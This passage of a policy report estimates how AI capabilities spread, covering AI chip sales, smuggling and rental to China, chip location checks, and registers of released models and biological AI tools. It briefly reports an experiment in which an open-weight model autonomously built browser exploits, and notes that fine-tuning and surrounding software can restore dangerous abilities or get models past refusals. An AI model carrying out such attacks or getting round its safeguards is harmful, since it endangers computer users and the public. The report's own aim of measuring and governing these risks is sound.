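| Google TPU v6e | 40,000 | 16,000–72,000 | 37,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 6,250–25,000 | 9,600 |

The range for the H100 and H200 is roughly 15 to 18 per cent either side of the central estimate, which is good given how few details companies disclose about the trade. Google's range is far wider, partly because Google mostly uses its chips itself and does not report sales of them. Epoch AI warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei too literally, because they are not based on a revenue model. It also gives the same number of Trainium2 chips for every quarter of 2024, which is clearly a yearly guess divided by four.

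*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) covers the main chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It omits smaller makers, but these five account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. Nvidia alone accounts for more than 60 per cent.

Totals also depend on when chips are counted. After delivery, chips may take some time to be installed in a data centre and start working. For Nvidia, Epoch AI relies on the sales in the company's accounts, which can lag behind shipments. In October 2026, Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation of chips, called Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales in its latest accounts, which ended in July.

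*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year, but that figure is less certain because its data on Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

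Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped roughly 800,000 chips in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in its second. The total computing power of its shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips were more powerful, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains. Counting chips without regard to performance would therefore have understated the growth in computing power.

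H100-equivalents have a similar weakness as a measure of how many models the world can run. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) therefore built an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as processing speed. In November 2026, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold. At those rates, computing power doubles in under nine months and capacity for agents in about five and a half.

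Both figures describe the same chips. The faster-growing one is the better guide to how many AI agents the world could run at once, whether they work as hackers or accountants. It also depends more on assumptions about what the agents are doing, because reading long documents uses a chip differently from writing a lot of text. TPP needs no such assumptions, which is a good reason to keep publishing it alongside the index.

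### Who owns the chips and where they are

SIPRI usually knows which country received a weapon, but chip makers' accounts rarely identify every buyer, so Epoch AI estimates ownership separately. It starts with total sales and allocates the chips to owners using comments by the makers, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. Epoch AI acknowledges that it relies heavily on free excerpts of industry research and that its estimates can't replace the paywalled material.

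Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers the largest American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese customers as a group. However, Epoch AI points out that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. A list of owners would therefore put a cloud company near the top and might leave out the developer that rents its chips.

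Melito and Juniewicz, in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, combined customs records with domestic production data to estimate where chips ended up. They found that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries combined.

The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. This is an improvement on SIPRI's database, which leaves out weapons that countries make for themselves.

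The American lead is so large that measuring in another unit would not reverse it. China's 10 per cent share is less certain. It would probably be higher by memory bandwidth, because H20s count for so little by TPP. Customs records may also miss smuggled chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's separate data on Chinese computer systems as a lower bound, since they include only verified systems and China discloses little. The gap is also visible in individual data centres. Cottier, of Epoch AI, estimated that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

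*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not determine who uses it, because many systems are available over the internet. A chip in Malaysia may have an American owner and a Chinese user. Deciding which of the three countries to credit is much the same problem as with weapons built under licence.

### Why the same chips do more each year

Unlike a tank, a chip delivered in 2020 can do more in 2026 without being upgraded, because developers have found ways to get the same results with less compute. Egan cites research finding that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months.

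The AI Diffusion rule's caps would have gradually loosened as the compute needed to train a given model fell. If that compute had kept halving every eight months, it would have halved four and a half times in the 36 months from January 2025 to the end of 2027. By then, 50,000 H100s could have trained a model that needed more than 1.1 million at the start.

*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, summarises a paper by Pilz, Heim and Brown on how this affects the spread of AI. The paper combines two trends. Better hardware lets a dollar buy more operations, and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. Training a model to identify images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

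Their two trends account for almost all of this fall. The number of operations a dollar could buy doubled about every two years, so it quadrupled over the four years. The compute needed for the test halved every nine months, a 40-fold reduction over the same period. Together these cut the cost about 160-fold, from $1,000 to roughly $6.

"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes two expected effects. The *access effect* makes a given level of ability cheaper, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* lets a given budget buy more ability, which helps the largest investors too. A dangerous capability will therefore tend to appear first at a large company and reach others later, even if the company never shares its model.

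An example shows both effects. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous skill takes 100,000 H100s running for three months, and that the compute needed halves every eight months. A leading company has 100,000 H100s, a smaller company has 12,500 and a university has 1,600, and none of them buys more chips.

| | H100s needed for the skill | Who can reach it | What the leader's chips are worth, in today's H100s |
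|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100,000 | Leader | 100,000 |
| After two years | 12,500 | Leader, smaller company | 800,000 |
| After four years | about 1,560 | All three | 6.4 million |

Chip statistics would show no change over the four years, although the number of actors with the skill had risen from one to three. By the time the smaller company had the original skill, the leader could have trained a model with eight times as much effective compute, and that model might have more dangerous skills that nobody else had yet.

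The leader would probably buy more chips, though. If it increased its stock 2.5 times a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for sales, it would have 625,000 H100s after two years. It would then have 50 times as many chips as the smaller company, up from 8 times, but the smaller company would still get the original skill on the same date. A wider lead for the biggest companies is therefore no reason to think that dangerous capabilities are spreading more slowly.

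Heim and Pilz acknowledge that their model is simple. It assumes that everyone benefits equally from new algorithms, but leading companies keep some of theirs secret. On some tasks, extra ability soon stops being useful, which lets others catch up. Leaders can also publish their weights, and then nobody else needs to pay for the training.

This last exception seems to me the most important one for measuring spread, because the best model an actor can have no longer depends on the size of its chip stock. The actor still has to pay to run the model, but that cost is falling too. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

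### Large projects and small groups

Chip counts are a good guide to who can train a leading model from scratch, because that still takes a huge number of chips in data centres that are hard to hide. A country with 1 per cent of the world's computing power is unlikely to do it first. Chip counts are also a good guide to how many copies of a model someone can run at once. A government with 100,000 suitable chips could run thousands of copies of an AI hacker, while a criminal with eight could run only a few.

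AI chip export figures are a poor guide to whether a criminal has an AI that can hack. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* an experiment in which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 attacked recent versions of the Firefox browser. Working offline and without human help, it studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six versions, for about $1,000 each.

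Assuming an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $1,000 pays for a server with eight of them for about two days. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in the third quarter of 2024 differ by about 254,000 chips, enough for more than 31,000 such servers. Some biological risks may involve even less compute. Heim and Pilz mention specialised models that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host. These models could help someone develop a biological weapon, and even training them may not take much compute.

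## Smuggled and rented AI chips

Export figures usually count a chip in the first country it reaches, but some chips do not stay there. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had sent the server to Malaysia before it was found in Shanghai, so an export count would presumably have placed it in Malaysia. Rented chips cause a different error, because they stay where the records place them but their users may be in another country.

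Most research on both problems concerns China, because American rules bar it from buying the best chips.

### Estimates of smuggling to China

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed that only hundreds of controlled AI chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023 (CNAS, 2023). Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number for 2024 at about 140,000, though the true figure could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The central estimate would be about 10 per cent of the computing power for training AI that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

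CNAS collected press reports of large deals and searched three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. These figures implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, but CNAS considered the listings unreliable because a seller can exaggerate and two sellers can advertise the same chips. CNAS therefore ran a simulation that repeatedly drew plausible values for the number of smuggling operations and the size of their orders, and took its estimate from the spread of the results.

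Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025. It compares its results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Zakaria | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
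| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

Epoch AI's total for the two years is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its figure for 2025 is higher than Zakaria's partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were newer, faster models.

The estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based part of its model on CNAS's model.

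### From court cases to a total

Epoch AI made two separate estimates, one from chips that went missing outside China and one from the market inside it. For the first, it listed every allegation it could find in indictments and the press. The allegations covered about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases accounted for almost 90 per cent of them.

The larger case concerns the American server maker Supermicro. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that people at the company sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a single customer, which passed most of them on. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the indictment, prosecutors specify only $510 million worth as reaching China, in April and May 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, suggests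 that the real amount was larger. The customer was reportedly a Bangkok firm, and running all the servers it received would have taken over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

The other large case is much less certain. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were in those warehouses. Nvidia also said it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

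To get from these cases to a total, Epoch AI in effect calculates:

*smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light*

It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also takes off about 20 per cent for inaccurate reports. Using the midpoints, the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents shrink to about 153,000. The answer then depends on how much smuggling journalists and investigators have found:

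| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Total by the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 191,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of this side gave a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the assumed detection rate accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. Its middle value of 25 per cent is a judgement, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Epoch AI argues that the rate should be higher than in some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught as often as tax evaders.

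Dividing by 25 per cent also multiplies any mistake in the cases by four. If Megaspeed's chips were never missing, the middle figure in the table falls from 612,000 to about 434,000.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists found more than 70 distributors in one investigation and nearly 100 shops in another. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. With 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, both near the middle of those ranges, the market would handle 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to about 146,000. Its simulation for both years gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

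Epoch AI then averaged the two simulations, which produced a narrower range than either had alone because a high draw from one often offsets a low draw from the other. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. But both estimates rely on investigative journalism, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. A range from about 200,000 to 2 million would be safer.

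Even so, the estimates are good enough to show that smuggling matters for China's total. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 5.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 excluding smuggled chips, and about 8.5 per cent including them. Ignoring smuggling may cause a proportionally larger error for the countries that the chips passed through. If export records count all of the Supermicro servers as Thailand's, they overstate its computing power by up to 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times what the AI Diffusion rule would have let a middle-group country buy in three years.

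### Billing addresses and customs records

Nvidia reports revenue by the customer's billing address. Singapore accounts for a large share of that revenue but receives few of the chips. According to the Taipei Times (2025), American lawmakers saw this as a sign that chips were ending up in China, while officials in Singapore and at Nvidia said many customers centralize their billing in Singapore.

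The official explanation could account for a large gap without any smuggling. A cloud company with a regional office in Singapore might order servers from Taiwan for a data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia's accounts would record a sale to Singapore, and Taiwan's customs would record an export to Malaysia. The gap is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, but it is a good reason not to use Nvidia's revenue table to work out where chips are.

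Customs records show where goods are shipped. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia grew from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. Notebookcheck puts Malaysia's imports at about $5.33 billion in the three months to April 2025, equal to roughly an eighth of Nvidia's worldwide sales that quarter. Nvidia would normally have to list a country with such a large share separately in its accounts, but it reports sales by billing address, which hides Malaysia's share. The comparison with Nvidia's sales is rough, because the customs value of a server includes much more than Nvidia's chips.

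These records do not identify the chip or the final user, and the customs category for computers mixes AI servers with laptops. Laptops can hardly explain a rise of this size. Malaysia was building data centres, and buyers were rushing to order before the AI Diffusion rule's caps took effect. Some of the servers may also have gone on to China, but Taiwan's figures do not cover shipments out of Malaysia.

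Comparing the exporting and importing countries' records of onward shipments helps, as it does with the UN Register of Conventional Arms. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. China does not forbid the sale of chips under US export controls, so an importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

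If all of the missing $3.2 billion was AI servers, at the same price per unit of computing power as in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or just over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. That figure is probably too high, because some of the servers may have been ordinary ones, and two customs offices can report different totals for innocent reasons, such as how they record goods that travel through a third country.

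Counting only documented shipments, as SIPRI's register does, gives a much smaller total. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in 2023–25. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS also used Chinese procurement records to identify another 56 chips that universities and research institutes had bought over about six months. It considers its figures almost certainly too low, but they are still useful because others can check the document behind each entry.

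Malaysia's own records may improve. Its trade minister said in an interview covered by Fortune (2025) that the US government had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and later that year Malaysia began to require permits for shipping AI chips of American origin. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes one seizure on suspicion of breaking export controls. Permits only record the shipments of companies that apply for them, so seizures and court cases will remain the main evidence about shipments made without them. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips per server, a common number, that would be about 7,300 chips.

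### Chips in one country and users in another

A company can use AI chips without owning them by renting computing power from a cloud provider. The Singapore company Megaspeed put Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. A count by owner would assign these chips to Singapore, a count by location to countries such as Malaysia, and a count by user to China.

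Even the owner's nationality is open to dispute. Grunewald cites reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as security, and that most of its directors were based in China. The owner's nationality matters for the law as well as for the statistics, because renting chips abroad to Chinese customers has generally been lawful only if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China. Limits on certain uses and on customers under sanctions also apply.

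The November 2026 licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies limits this freedom. Licence applications could also give American officials a better record of who will use exported chips. The requirement applies at export, so it may have less effect on chips already abroad.

Engineers can also train a model on rented chips abroad and bring it home. Fortune (2025) covers a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. If they were right, China would have gained new models without any change in its stock of chips.

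A chip's owner and user can differ within China too. According to financing filings that Grunewald describes, Moonshot AI, developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings.

There is much less public evidence about the scale of rental than about smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. It subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that offer no cloud services, and computing power reserved for leading American developers. This is an upper limit on how much Chinese companies could be renting, since they compete for these chips with customers from everywhere else. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's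 AI computing power.

A better estimate would need the cloud companies' own customer records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for rules that make providers check who their customers are, because without them the US government cannot know how China uses this computing power.

### Checking weapons and chips after delivery

Arms exporters face a similar problem, because a buyer can pass a weapon on years after delivery. Sweden delivered portable rocket launchers to Venezuela in the 1980s, and some turned up with Colombian rebels in 2008. *Post-shipment Control Measures* (Varisco, Brockmann and Robin, 2020) describes how some governments send officials to check that the authorised user still has the exported weapons. The United States has done so since 1990. Switzerland, Czechia and Germany had also begun inspections by 2020, while Britain had decided against them.

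Blue Lantern, the American programme that monitors commercial arms sales, carried out 102 inspections in 2019, equal to less than 0.5 per cent of the licence applications that officials assessed that year. It documented five cases of unauthorised transfer. Officials choose which sales to inspect and tend to look where they see warning signs, so the rate of about 5 per cent among inspected sales can't be applied to all sales. A random sample would give a better estimate of diversion but would probably catch fewer offenders.

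Some importing governments see inspections as an insult to their sovereignty, and inspections take money and staff. Exporters can also lose sales over them. South Africa changed its inspection rules after some customers refused to accept them and arms companies lobbied for a change.

The US Commerce Department already visits some foreign buyers of goods with both civilian and military uses, which include AI chips. Chips also allow a cheaper kind of check, because they can answer a signal from a distant computer. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

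*greatest possible distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2*

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in China. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's CSET describes a comparison of five ways to track AI chips, including satellite positioning and video inspections. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all the researchers' standards for security, accuracy and reliability. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. Feldgoise still sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result, and warns that timed signals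 have serious limitations.

| Check | What it records | Main difficulty | Status in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of exported weapons | Whether the authorised user still has the weapon, and how it is stored and used | Sovereignty, cost, lost sales | Long-running government programmes |
| Inspection of exported chips | Whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be | Few inspectors, many sites | Government visits to selected buyers |
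| Timed signals | How far a chip can be from a trusted server | Slow replies are ambiguous; foreign buyers may distrust the chips | A proposal before Congress |

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the act would require security features on advanced chips before export, possibly including regular location checks, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion. The paper also questions whether buyers would keep trusting American technology with such controls built in. The act was still a proposal at the end of October 2026. CNAS thinks the Commerce Department could act without it, by making regular proof of location a condition of export licences.

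Tech Policy Press objects that tracking chips in real time is not feasible on a large scale. This objection is weaker against occasional checks, which IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers feasible in software and relatively cheap. Tech Policy Press's other objection, that a chip's location does not show who is using it, is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

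IAPS, a think tank, suggests combining location checks with a central register of chips. CNAS proposes that companies notify the Commerce Department whenever they export a controlled chip, move it to another country or sell it to a new owner. Together, these measures would come closer to SIPRI's register of arms deals than anything that now exists for chips, with the advantage of also covering later moves. Neither would record who rents the chips unless cloud providers also had to report their customers.

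## Registers of released AI models

An attacker who has chips still needs a model to run on them. AI's closest equivalent to SIPRI's register of arms deals is a list of models showing what each one can do and who can get it. Epoch AI keeps a general list of models, but two narrower projects come closer to measuring spread. One followed the models that caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3 between 2020 and 2022. The other, from 2025, rated AI tools for biology by how much they could help someone do harm.

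### Catching up with GPT-3

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. Outsiders could use it through an online service but could not download it. Two years later Ben Cottier, then at the think tank Rethink Priorities, built a database to find out how long others had taken to get an equivalent model.

His rule admitted models that predict the next piece of text, use the whole network for every piece, and took at least 10²³ operations to train. GPT-3 itself took about three times that:

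*training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens of training text = 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³*

(Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and adjusting the weights afterwards takes about four more.)

Cottier admitted that compute was a flawed proxy for ability, because developers can waste it, so he also compared the models' test results with GPT-3's. The compute threshold was already becoming outdated. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, his summary of the project, estimates that research on balancing a model's size against its training data had cut the compute needed to equal GPT-3 to about a third. That is roughly 1.05 × 10²³ operations, so close to the threshold that a little more progress would have left a model as good as GPT-3 off the list.

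For each model he tried to record when the developer produced it, the training compute and its cost, the size of the team and how the model compared with GPT-3. Cottier warned on the database's cover sheet that most of the cells would stay empty. He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3. These are the main dates:

| Event | Date | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind produces Gopher, a better model | December 2020 | 7 |
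| DeepMind publishes its paper on Gopher | December 2021 | about 19 |
| Meta offers the weights of OPT-175B, a roughly equal model, to approved researchers | May 2022 | 23 |
| Cottier still knows of no clearly better model that anyone can download at once | November 2022 | about 30 |

It took either 7 months or about 19 to beat GPT-3, depending on whether we date Gopher from its production or its publication. A register that relied on announcements would have recorded Gopher a year late.

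The 23-month figure for OPT-175B depends on how close to GPT-3 a model must be to count as its equal. OPT-175B's average accuracy on 14 tests was about 2 per cent below GPT-3's, the largest gap that Cottier allowed, and he called that limit somewhat arbitrary. It can also be unclear whether a model is openly available. GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and the company now called Z.ai announced in August 2022, was probably better than GPT-3. Cottier describes it in one part of his summary as needing approval to download and in another as available to anyone. If anyone could download it, the wait for an open model better than GPT-3 was probably 27 months.

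Cottier looked for four routes by which a capability spreads:

- **Open publication:** the developer makes the model available.
- **Replication:** someone else trains a model of the same design from scratch and gets results within 2 per cent of the original's.
- **Incremental research:** a developer changes a known method slightly and gets a comparable or better model.
- **Multiple discovery:** two developers have the same idea independently.

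Until May 2022, developers mostly obtained GPT-3-like models through incremental research. Cottier counted nine such models, none with widely accessible weights. OPT-175B changed that, because more people could get its weights than had ever built a model of this kind. Cottier left out theft and leaks, which did not seem to have contributed.

He also concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model before GPT-3 appeared, but did not realise how useful it would be until GPT-3 succeeded. A register of models would not show the spread of this kind of insight.

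Far more people could use these models than could build them. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that nobody had publicly built one in the first two years without the involvement of a company that specialised in AI research and had more than $10 million. But he thought hundreds to thousands of people could run one on their own. He put the final training run for GPT-3 at about $12 million, while running BLOOM, an open model of similar size, for a day cost about $240.

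Most of this is now out of date. Open models now take months to match leading closed ones, down from about two years. Cottier's rule would also exclude DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two well-known Chinese open-weight models, because they use only part of the network for each token. His four routes are less dated, although distillation doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

### Rating tools for biology

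In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. Most of the tools it covers are specialised models that analyse or design biological material such as proteins. Scientists use them to develop drugs and vaccines, but some could also help make a pathogen more dangerous.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) defined eight categories of tools, ranging from protein engineering and vaccine design to the automation of experiments. It found 1,131 tools in these categories, from 76 countries, though *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the number as 1,107. From these, the index shortlisted 57 tools that represented the state of the art.

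The team assessed each of the 57 on two things. One was its capabilities that would be relevant to misuse. The other was its maturity and availability, meaning roughly whether the tool works well enough to use and whether people can get it. A composite score combined the two and put each tool in one of three groups:

| Group | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
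| Amber: consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

Of the red group, 61.5 per cent, or 8 of the 13, were fully open source.

That figure needs some care because the group has only 13 tools, so reclassifying one would move the share by nearly eight percentage points. Availability is also part of the score, so an open tool was presumably more likely to end up in the red group. Chan and colleagues report that the same index showed no correlation between a tool's dangerous capabilities and how accessible it was. This is a better guide to how developers behave, and it suggests that they were not restricting the more dangerous tools any more than the others. Bengio and colleagues also cite a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3 per cent of which had any safeguards.

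Combining capability and availability into one score makes sense for deciding which tools need attention first. It is less useful for measuring spread, because a tool's score could rise when its developer improves it or when the developer puts it online. SIPRI's value for a tank does not depend on how easy the tank is to buy. Publishing the two scores separately would let readers see which had changed.

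The index does not name its 57 tools. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid helping anyone misuse them. That seems right, since a public list of the most dangerous free tools would make it easier for such people to find them. But without the names, outsiders can't check whether a particular tool belongs in the red group. Perlo Freeman had a similar complaint about SIPRI's undisclosed values, though SIPRI has a much weaker reason for withholding them.

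Manlangit and colleagues wanted to compare the tools with national laws, so they had to build a substitute list at a hackathon. They took 361 protein engineering models from an Epoch AI dataset and assigned 103 to countries by the affiliation of each paper's corresponding author, including 42 to the United States and 11 to Britain. They also noticed that Epoch AI's general dataset listed only the original version of one family of protein design tools, while the specialised dataset listed several, and that the general dataset omitted another influential tool. General registers probably undercount specialised tools, which matter most here.

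### The two registers compared

The five questions about counting weapons give quite different answers for the two projects:

| | Cottier's database | Global Risk Index |
|---|---|---|
| What is the item? | A language model above a compute threshold | A biological tool near the frontier |
| What is it worth? | Training compute, cost and test results | Capability combined with maturity and availability |
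| When does it count? | When the developer produced it | When the team assessed it |
| Who are the supplier and recipient? | A named developer; a rough estimate of possible users | A developer's country; no recipients |
| What does it miss? | Secret models and later changes to listed ones | Newer tools and combinations of tools |

Training compute would be a poor way to choose or value biological tools. Governments have used it in reporting rules because it predicts the abilities of chatbots well, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute predicts those of biological tools. Zakaria says developers can build many of these tools with modest compute and public data. A register with Cottier's threshold would probably leave out most of the tools in the index.

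Neither project handles combinations well. Zakaria warns that the risk from a biological tool changes fundamentally when someone connects it to a general-purpose model that can plan, or to an agent that can run it repeatedly. Chan and colleagues describe evidence that the software around a model can make it more capable and get it to help with requests it would otherwise refuse. Two entries that each look harmless could therefore be dangerous together, whereas SIPRI can value a tank and an aircraft separately with little loss of accuracy.

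### A transfer without a recipient

A release of open weights has a supplier but no particular recipient, so it meets only half of Wezeman's definition of an arms flow. An entry in a model register does not show how many people, if any, use the model. Although the weights are free, the entry is more like a listing in an arms company's catalogue than a record of a delivery.

One of the best checks on arms data is to compare an exporter's report to the UN with the importer's. Registers of open models can't be checked this way, because nobody reports importing a model. Researchers could instead compare two registers compiled by different teams and use the overlap to estimate how many models both missed. The estimate would probably be too low, because both teams are likely to miss obscure models.

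Some releases have identifiable recipients. Meta required researchers to apply for the weights of OPT-175B, so it had, in effect, a list of who could get them, although Cottier could only estimate the number from outside the company. A register should therefore record the terms of access as well as the release date. For weights that anyone can download, the number of users has to be estimated from other data, such as counts of downloads and modified copies.

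### Valuing a model by what a skilled user could get out of it

SIPRI gives an aircraft the same value however good the recipient's pilots are. This works because SIPRI names the recipient, so readers can judge that country's air force. Recipients can't be listed in a model register, so whoever assigns a value to a model has to assume one.

The assumption matters because people can make a model more dangerous after its release. Chan and colleagues describe a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants that evade the immune system. A register that valued the model at its release would not have included this ability.

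Tse and colleagues therefore want evaluators to judge open weights by what a well-resourced group could build from them. They also recommend a lower threshold for concern than for closed models, whose providers can still reduce some of the risk.

Fine-tuning can change how models rank on a test of dangerous ability. Suppose model A scores 50 as released and 55 after a skilled team fine-tunes it. Model B scores 30 as released, because its developer filtered the training data, but 65 after the same work. A register of models as released would rank A first, although B is the greater concern for anyone worried about a skilled attacker.

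Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluators often leave the imaginary user's skill vague, which makes their results hard to compare. He proposes that they specify six things about the user before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The fine-tuned score of 65 means little unless we know what skill and resources the fine-tuning required and how long it took.

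Some developers already do part of this. According to Zhang, before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it assessed how well the model would resist tampering. On a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks, but found that other leading open-weight models did about as well.

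The main difficulty is that nobody can establish the most that a user could ever get a model to do. If one team fails to produce a dangerous version, a better team or a new method may still succeed. Fine-tuning and retesting every model would also cost far more than copying its size and date from a web page. A sensible compromise would be to test only the models that look most worrying and to record the assumed user, the budget and the date next to each score. The scores would need to be updated as methods improve, much as SIPRI revises its series.

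### The case for keeping registers

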